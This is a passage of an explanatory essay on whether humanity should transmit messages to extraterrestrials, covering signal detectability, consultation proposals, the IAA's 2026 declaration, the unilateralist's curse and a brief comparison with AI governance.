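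Little of this gap comes from a basic difference between radar and messages. The formula would give a range of about 2,700 light years if the Evpatoria dish sent a pure tone for an hour, and the Teen Age Message opened with a plain tone. A radar loses nearly all its range when it spreads its power over many frequencies, as the two Arecibo rows from Haqq-Misra and colleagues show. According to Billingham and Benford, Arecibo sent its pure tone for only about an hour a year, while setting up the broader signal. If so, the radar rarely had a range of 12,000 light years.

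AAS Nova's *Selections from 2025* (2025), a digest from the American Astronomical Society, reports that our strongest signals could be detected 12,000 light years away. Detection at that distance is still far in the future, because planetary radar began only around 1960 and its signals have travelled no more than about 65 light years. The beams already sent will keep travelling, and nobody can call them back.

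### Television, phones and spacecraft

Leakage is much fainter, as Brin said, but the detection range of "half a light year" depends on a modest receiver. Haqq-Misra and colleagues find that an array with a square kilometre of collecting area could detect a television station's carrier wave, the steady tone at the centre of its signal, from 50 light years away. Billingham and Benford calculate that the same area is needed at that distance. By their figures, a telescope like Parkes in Australia would be about 70 times too insensitive to detect the signal from Alpha Centauri. Observing for months wouldn't help much, because Earth's rotation carries each station out of view after about an hour. Shostak once suggested that an antenna the size of Chicago could find us from a few hundred light years away. Billingham and Benford estimated that such an antenna would cost 60 trillion dollars, close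 to the world's annual output at the time.

The estimates for military radar differ even more. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list a range of 60,000 light years for PAVE PAWS, an American missile-warning radar of the kind that Zaitsev cited in 2006, but their own formula and inputs give about 3,000. Even this lower figure assumes that all the power is within a tenth of a hertz. If the radar spread it over a megahertz, the range would be less than one light year. Billingham and Benford say that newer military radars hop across many frequencies, in which case Zaitsev was wise to switch to planetary radar.

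*Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, a 2026 paper on planet-wide leakage, describes a shift from a few powerful transmitters on narrow frequencies to millions of overlapping weak ones, which from far away would look like faint, featureless noise. In *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures*, Prabu, DeBoer and colleagues (2026) note that everyday transmissions such as those of airport radars are probably much fainter than a deliberate beacon but may last longer, so a distant listener could go back and check.

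The best modern evidence for the barn-door argument comes from the Deep Space Network, which Zaitsev left out of his calculation. Fan and colleagues examined its schedules from 2005 to 2025 and found that its beams had covered about 15 per cent of the sky, some 80 times the area Zaitsev gave for radar. The beams had not reached the other 85 per cent. The Green Bank Telescope, a 100-metre dish in West Virginia, could detect a typical 20-kilowatt beam from 23 light years away, and an array as sensitive as the SKA could detect it from about 80 light years.

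### Would we have to ban radar first?

Zaitsev was right that astronomers won't give up radar. *Ground-Based Radar Tracking of Near-Earth Objects With VLBI Radio Telescopes*, a 2025 paper on extending this tracking to the southern hemisphere, explains that radar helps to predict close approaches by asteroids. In 2015, Arecibo could have detected 253 near-Earth asteroids and Goldstone 131. Arecibo, the strongest radar on Zaitsev's list, has since closed for reasons unrelated to concerns about extraterrestrials.

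It doesn't follow that messages are acceptable. People can reasonably accept a small risk from radar because they get protection from asteroids in return, and then refuse a smaller risk that comes with a smaller benefit. Haqq-Misra and colleagues set this out as a pair of sums:

- Value of messaging = *p* × *M* + other benefits − cost
- Value of ordinary radio = *p* × *M* + usefulness on Earth

Here *p* is the probability that somebody detects the signal, and *M* is the average effect of their response, with good and bad outcomes weighted by probability. *p* depends on how many civilizations exist, how many of them keep suitable telescopes, and the volume of space in which the signal is detectable, and we control only the volume. The authors think that nobody can estimate *M*, or even tell whether it is positive. They assume that radio is too useful to give up regardless of *M*, and they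 reason that messages fainter than the leakage add no risk and can continue for their educational value. They leave open whether to send long, powerful transmissions, since that depends on *M*.

This is fair for the faintest messages. The Lone Signal project, which used a dish at Madley in England, had an estimated range of 1.5 light years, and no star besides the Sun is that close. But comparing the total volumes covered by messages and radar hides where they don't overlap. A narrow beam aimed at a star that no radar has hit reaches a place where radar hasn't revealed us.

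Among the dissenters, Billingham and Benford want international meetings to discuss future leakage as well as messages. They have in mind microwave beams that could one day carry power to spacecraft, with an EIRP of around 10¹⁷ watts, or 5,000 times that of Arecibo's radar.

### Why transmit if everyone already knows?

Brin thinks the most damaging reply to the barn-door argument is that it contradicts the motive for transmitting. People who transmit in order to be noticed must believe that Earth has not been noticed yet, so they can't defend the transmission by saying that it changes nothing. Brin quotes Michaud's version: "The advocates of Active SETI want their efforts to have consequences."

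Zaitsev could answer that silent civilizations, if they are timid as he believed, may need coaxing to reply, which a stray radar beam does not provide. A civilization that has known about us for years might reply only when somebody addresses it. This argument is consistent, but making it means accepting that a message can change how others behave towards Earth, which is why Brin wants people to discuss messages before sending them.

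Zaitsev could also say that messages and radar have different audiences. His calculation concerns a hostile super-civilization, which might watch the whole sky all the time and so find the radars anyway. A message would then reveal us only to weaker civilizations that watch less. This is probably his best answer, though it works only if the weaker ones are harmless. A third answer appears in Centauri Dreams' *Calls Into the Cosmos* (2008), which quotes the writer Larry Klaes on Zaitsev's views. Zaitsev felt that cultures bent on harming us would find us eventually, so we had better seek them out first. This answer gives up the claim that they have already found us.

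In the sums above, the same probability *p* multiplies both the good outcomes and the bad ones. If a message is a million times less likely than radar to bring an attack, it is also a million times less likely to bring a friendly reply, unless its content makes the difference. According to Billingham and Benford's figures, nobody at the target stars of Cosmic Call 1 could read the content without a telescope larger than the SKA.

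Brin pointed out that the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere reveals life but not technology. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago, so the evidence has had time to cross the galaxy thousands of times. Atmospheric signs of industry are detectable only from much closer. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that a planned six-metre space telescope, observing for 300 hours, could detect nitrogen dioxide from engines and power stations at 5.7 light years. They used 1980 pollution levels, which were two to three times higher than today's. City lights would be undetectable beyond 0.04 light years.

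Oxygen could still help somebody find our transmitters by giving them a reason to watch. This matters most for observers near the plane of Earth's orbit. They can see Earth pass in front of the Sun, and because most of our spacecraft are in the same plane, NASA's beams point toward them about 20 times as often as the average for the sky. Fan and colleagues estimate that an observer there who listened during an alignment of Earth and Mars in the past 20 years had a 77 per cent chance of listening during a transmission. The barn-door argument is largely correct within that band, out to a few tens of light years. Messages sent to stars there would add the least to Earth's exposure.

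## Who may decide to transmit, and the comparison with AI

A sender who aimed only at stars already in the path of NASA's beams would add very little to Earth's exposure, but would still be making that choice for everyone without asking them. Brin's demand for consultation rests on that fact and doesn't assume that aliens are hostile. He argues that the sender owes other people a discussion first because nobody can take back a message or foresee its consequences. He accepts that the discussion might end in permission if a careful study found that the combined possible dangers fell below some acceptable level.

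Brin proposed to begin with a symposium at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), where biologists, anthropologists and historians of first contact would already be present. Larger public meetings would follow. They could also discuss who may speak for humanity, which Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* puts first among the problems that METI's supporters play down. But Brin's argument is mostly about the danger of transmitting, which agreement on the wording of a message would not change.

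Brin's main precedent is the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists voluntarily stopped research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). However, the biologists could reduce the risk by containing the organisms in the laboratory and learn more about it by experiment, while people at a METI conference would have neither option.

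Brin also cites NASA's sterilization of its probes as a precedent, and the people responsible for that work seem to accept the parallel. NASA's planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley, and a former head of the office, John Rummel, signed the dissenters' joint statement in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017). But NASA can refuse to launch a contaminated probe of its own, while nobody has similar authority over the world's radio dishes.

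### Would a pause ever end?

Shostak thinks any pause for consultation would become permanent. He argues that, however small the chance of a devastating response, the consequences could be lethal, and so "there is no acceptable level of risk". A journalist writing for Centauri Dreams thought he was probably right, and asked whether we want to be a civilization "forever shackled by fear".

*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues mathematically that deciding whether a transmission is safe is at least as hard as the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will ever stop. No single procedure can answer that question for every program. A moratorium therefore can't rest solely on the hope that more information will settle the matter. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people reasonably estimate many risks that they can't calculate with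 certainty. As a compromise, the paper suggests searching and transmitting together until one of them succeeds. This gives the policy a definite end point, but transmissions would begin before the discussion Brin wants.

Brin replies that excessive caution is a real danger and that other sciences have learned to manage it, citing Asilomar as an example. He adds that no moratorium could last. In the early 2010s, he expected that transmitters detectable from other stars would be privately owned within a decade or two.

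The Asilomar part of this reply is good, but the part about private transmitters doesn't really answer the objection. Shostak predicts that a consultation would never approve transmission. If a pause ends because private owners ignore it, his prediction still holds. One of Brin's own predictions also supports Shostak. In his 2015 editorial, Brin proposed that a few dozen educated citizens hear five minutes of argument from each side and vote, then receive several hours of teaching and vote again. He expected a majority to favour METI at first and an extended moratorium by the end, and said that straw polls at the Royal Society and the AAAS had gone this way. The result would depend a good deal on who did the teaching, but if Brin is right, a well-informed public would choose to wait.

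It would help to state in advance which findings would justify transmitting. A reader commenting on the dissenters' 2017 statement asked for such "exit points" and said that waiting a century would be fine, but perhaps not a millennium. The dissenters have suggested how long a pause might last and who might take part, but have not said what evidence would end it.

Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist who used to work at the SETI Institute and is now METI's most active supporter, doubts that a rule could hold even after a detection, when nearly everyone wants one. He argues that any detection would set off uncontrolled replies, since astronomers would announce it and anybody with a transmitter could answer. This is quite likely, but it is a reason to settle the procedure before a detection. It doesn't justify transmitting now, because those replies would come only if somebody found a signal, while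 an unprompted message exposes Earth even if nobody ever does.

The anthropologist John Traphagan approaches the question through informed consent, the principle in research ethics that people should understand and agree to an experiment on them before it begins. Applied strictly, this principle would require far more than Brin does. Eight billion people can't each agree to a transmission, their descendants can't agree at all, and nobody can ask the recipients without first contacting them. Strict consent would therefore forbid METI for good, as Shostak feared, and probably planetary radar too. Brin's proposal is much closer to a weaker rule that medical ethics has for similar cases. American researchers who test emergency treatments on unconscious patients may sometimes proceed without individual consent, but they have to consult the community beforehand.

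### The rules since 2006

After dropping the consultation clause from the Second Protocol, the academy's SETI committee moved to measuring transmissions instead of restricting them. In 2007 it adopted the San Marino Scale, which Iván Almár and Paul Shuch had developed to rate a transmission's significance from 1 to 10. The rating is the sum of two scores, one for the signal's strength compared with the Sun's radio output at the same frequency and one for its character. A radar beam with no message gets the lowest character score, and a reply to a detected signal gets the highest. The scale lets people compare transmissions, but a rating doesn't oblige the sender to do anything.

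In February 2015 the AAAS meeting in San Jose included a debate on METI, much as Brin had suggested. Around the same time a group of scientists and others, including Elon Musk, signed a statement saying that a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must take place before any message is sent. They also wanted the decision to rest on a worldwide consensus. This is a considerably stronger demand than Brin's call for discussion, which could end without agreement.

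Two organizations responded to the dispute in opposite ways that year. Vakoch founded METI International, which Universe Today's *Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* says promotes messages as a new approach to the search. Breakthrough Message, a competition to design a message, promised to transmit nothing until there had been a wide debate about the risks and rewards, though this promise did not bind any other group.

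METI International went ahead in October 2017, when it and the Sónar music festival in Barcelona sent a message from a dish near Tromsø, Norway, to Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. The organizers announced the transmission a month later. The message should arrive in 2030, and a reply could reach Earth around 2042. Vakoch describes the project in *Gained in Translation*, an episode of the radio show Big Picture Science.

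The academy began reviewing its rules again in 2022. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how a task group redrafted the 2010 Declaration of Principles, which had replaced the First Protocol. The group had the most trouble with the clause on replies. The October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 version, the August 2025 draft was looser, and the September draft ruled out any reply until consultations had finished. The group also decided that nobody would sign the declaration, because it should be the shared responsibility of everyone in the field.

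The final text is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026). Under Principle 7, researchers should cooperate with consultations held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and "no reply should be sent" until these are over. The principle leaves the procedure to a separate agreement. A footnote excludes unprompted messages (METI) as a "separate and distinct subject".

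In its press release of 5 June, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says that a decision to reply belongs to all of humanity. Brin had asked long before why consultation should be a good idea for replies and not for first messages. One possible reason is that a reply certainly has a recipient, while most unprompted messages probably reach no one. But someone who replies knows that the senders exist and has some idea what they are like, while someone who transmits blindly takes the same irreversible step knowing less. If the decision to reply belongs to humanity, it is hard to see why the decision to send a first message doesn't.

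The press release also says that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. According to Garrett and colleagues, the task group invited that many people to comment on the August draft and got 30 responses. This shows how hard it is to consult widely even among people who work on the subject, though it doesn't make the declaration a bad one.

Neither the declaration nor any other international rule specifically requires a private sender to consult anyone. The sender usually needs a national licence to use a frequency, but governments issue these licences mainly to prevent interference with other users. In 2000, the academy proposed an international decision process to the United Nations. The dissenters say the UN noted the proposal and filed it.

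Brin thinks a voluntary rule could still have worked through the owners of the dishes. The dissenters could have taken the original Second Protocol to the Russian and Crimean authorities, who might at least have asked Zaitsev why he opposed discussing his plans. The SETI Institute offers some support for this idea, since Brin reports that transmitting from its facilities would break agreements with its donors. Such a rule has less force over senders who own their transmitters, and Brin expected such senders to become common.

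### The unilateralist's curse

Many people could each transmit alone, which creates a general problem that Bostrom and his co-authors, philosophers and researchers then at Oxford, call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can take a step that affects everybody, the step happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic party decides. This can happen even if all the parties want the common good and make only honest mistakes.

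METI closely fits the situation that *The Unilateralist's Curse* describes, although neither the 2013 draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas nor the main text of the 2016 paper mentions it. Their examples include a country that cools the climate without its neighbours' agreement, and Thomas Austin, who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859.

Suppose that a message would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* parties able to send it has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that they all judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that somebody transmits is

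1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 5 per cent, this comes to 23 per cent for five parties and 64 per cent for 20. Brin's forecast about private transmitters is therefore worrying even if the new owners are as careful as the old ones. The formula assumes that the parties make mistakes independently. If they all read the same papers and make the same mistake, the probability stays at 5 per cent however many parties there are.

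In the paper's version, each party's estimate of the act's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single party has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking it positive. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do this:

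- **Share information.** The parties exchange their evidence and reasons, and may come to agree. This is essentially Brin's proposal, but the authors warn that people often still disagree after a full discussion.
- **Discount your own optimism.** A party asks what the act is probably worth, given that everyone else has judged it a mistake. In one version of the model, where a lone party should act on any positive estimate, each of two parties should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four for an estimate above 1.
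- **Defer to the group.** A party keeps its own opinion but follows an existing law or custom, a majority vote, or its best guess at how a vote would go.

Voting works well if the errors are independent. With five parties and a 5 per cent chance of error each, the chance that a majority wrongly approves a message is about 0.1 per cent, compared with a 23 per cent chance that at least one party wrongly transmits when each can act alone. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, since any one party can block a good message. If 20 parties each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless and useful message, they would block it 64 per cent of the time. The worldwide consensus that the 2015 signatories wanted could easily work like this, and Shostak's fear of a permanent pause applies much more to such a consensus than to a majority vote.

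Deciding who should vote is harder. The paper's simplest rule counts only the votes of those able to act, but this leaves out people who could have acquired the means and decided against it. A vote among the owners of interstellar transmitters would have this bias, because people who build such transmitters tend to want to use them. A vote among everyone affected would be fairer, but it brings back the difficulty of consulting eight billion people.

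Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The draft adds the case of Galileo, who by the same reasoning should perhaps have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses such cases as its main argument against the principle. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies strongly discouraged independent action, which the curse may have offset. They also concede in the draft that correcting one bias while leaving its opposite in place could make things worse, and that better coordination helps criminal cartels as much as anyone.

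The historical objection is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere. But other astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, whereas nobody can take back a message once it is sent. A more relevant reply is that METI may already be restrained enough. Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* (2017) counts only about a dozen deliberate messages in the four decades after Arecibo. It is unclear how much of this restraint comes from caution and how much from lack of money or interest, and cheaper transmitters would weaken only the latter.

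### How far the comparison with AI goes

Steven Johnson compared METI with AI in a 2017 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, after interviewing both sides of the METI dispute. In the passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he proposes a special class for decisions that carry even a slight risk of human extinction. He puts superintelligent computers and METI in this class and wants some new form of global oversight for both, because otherwise "the gamblers will always set the agenda".

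In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that institutions usually limit the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. The curse matters most where such protection is missing, which tends to happen with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. Armstrong's example of a case with all three was future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016. METI has the first two, but its technology is fairly old.

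In both METI and AI, a few people can make a decision whose worst results would fall on everyone, and they can say that somebody else will do it anyway. This excuse is weak for METI because if another group transmits first, a second message does nothing to reduce the danger. An AI company can at least argue that it would be more careful than the rival that would take its place, although every company can say this.

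AI researchers have also asked for something like the remedies above. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had also signed the 2015 statement on METI. None of the leading companies paused. As at Asilomar, many of the people asking for restraint were close to the work, whereas the dissenters in METI have mostly been people who had no wish to transmit.

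Neither Johnson's passage nor Armstrong's reply addresses how differently the two risks unfold, which limits the comparison. AI developers can test a system before release. OpenAI, for example, spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Problems that escape testing often show up within months of release. The sender of a message can test the transmitter but not the response, and has to wait decades for any evidence. However, AI companies compete for enormous profits, so they would lose far more by pausing than message senders would.

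These differences affect which remedies make sense. The Long Now Foundation's *Steven Johnson Takes a Long Now Perspective on the Superintelligence Threat* includes a warning from the writer Stewart Brand against settling on solutions to long-term problems too early, since some problems disappear and others have answers nobody could have imagined. That advice is sensible when people can watch a technology develop and change the rules as they learn. Brin took a similar approach to AI in a 2023 essay for *Wired*, where he proposed giving AI systems lasting identities so that they could compete with and expose one another, instead of relying mainly on agreement beforehand. Such a system needs misconduct to become visible while there is still time to respond, whereas objections to a message to the stars can stop it only before it is sent.
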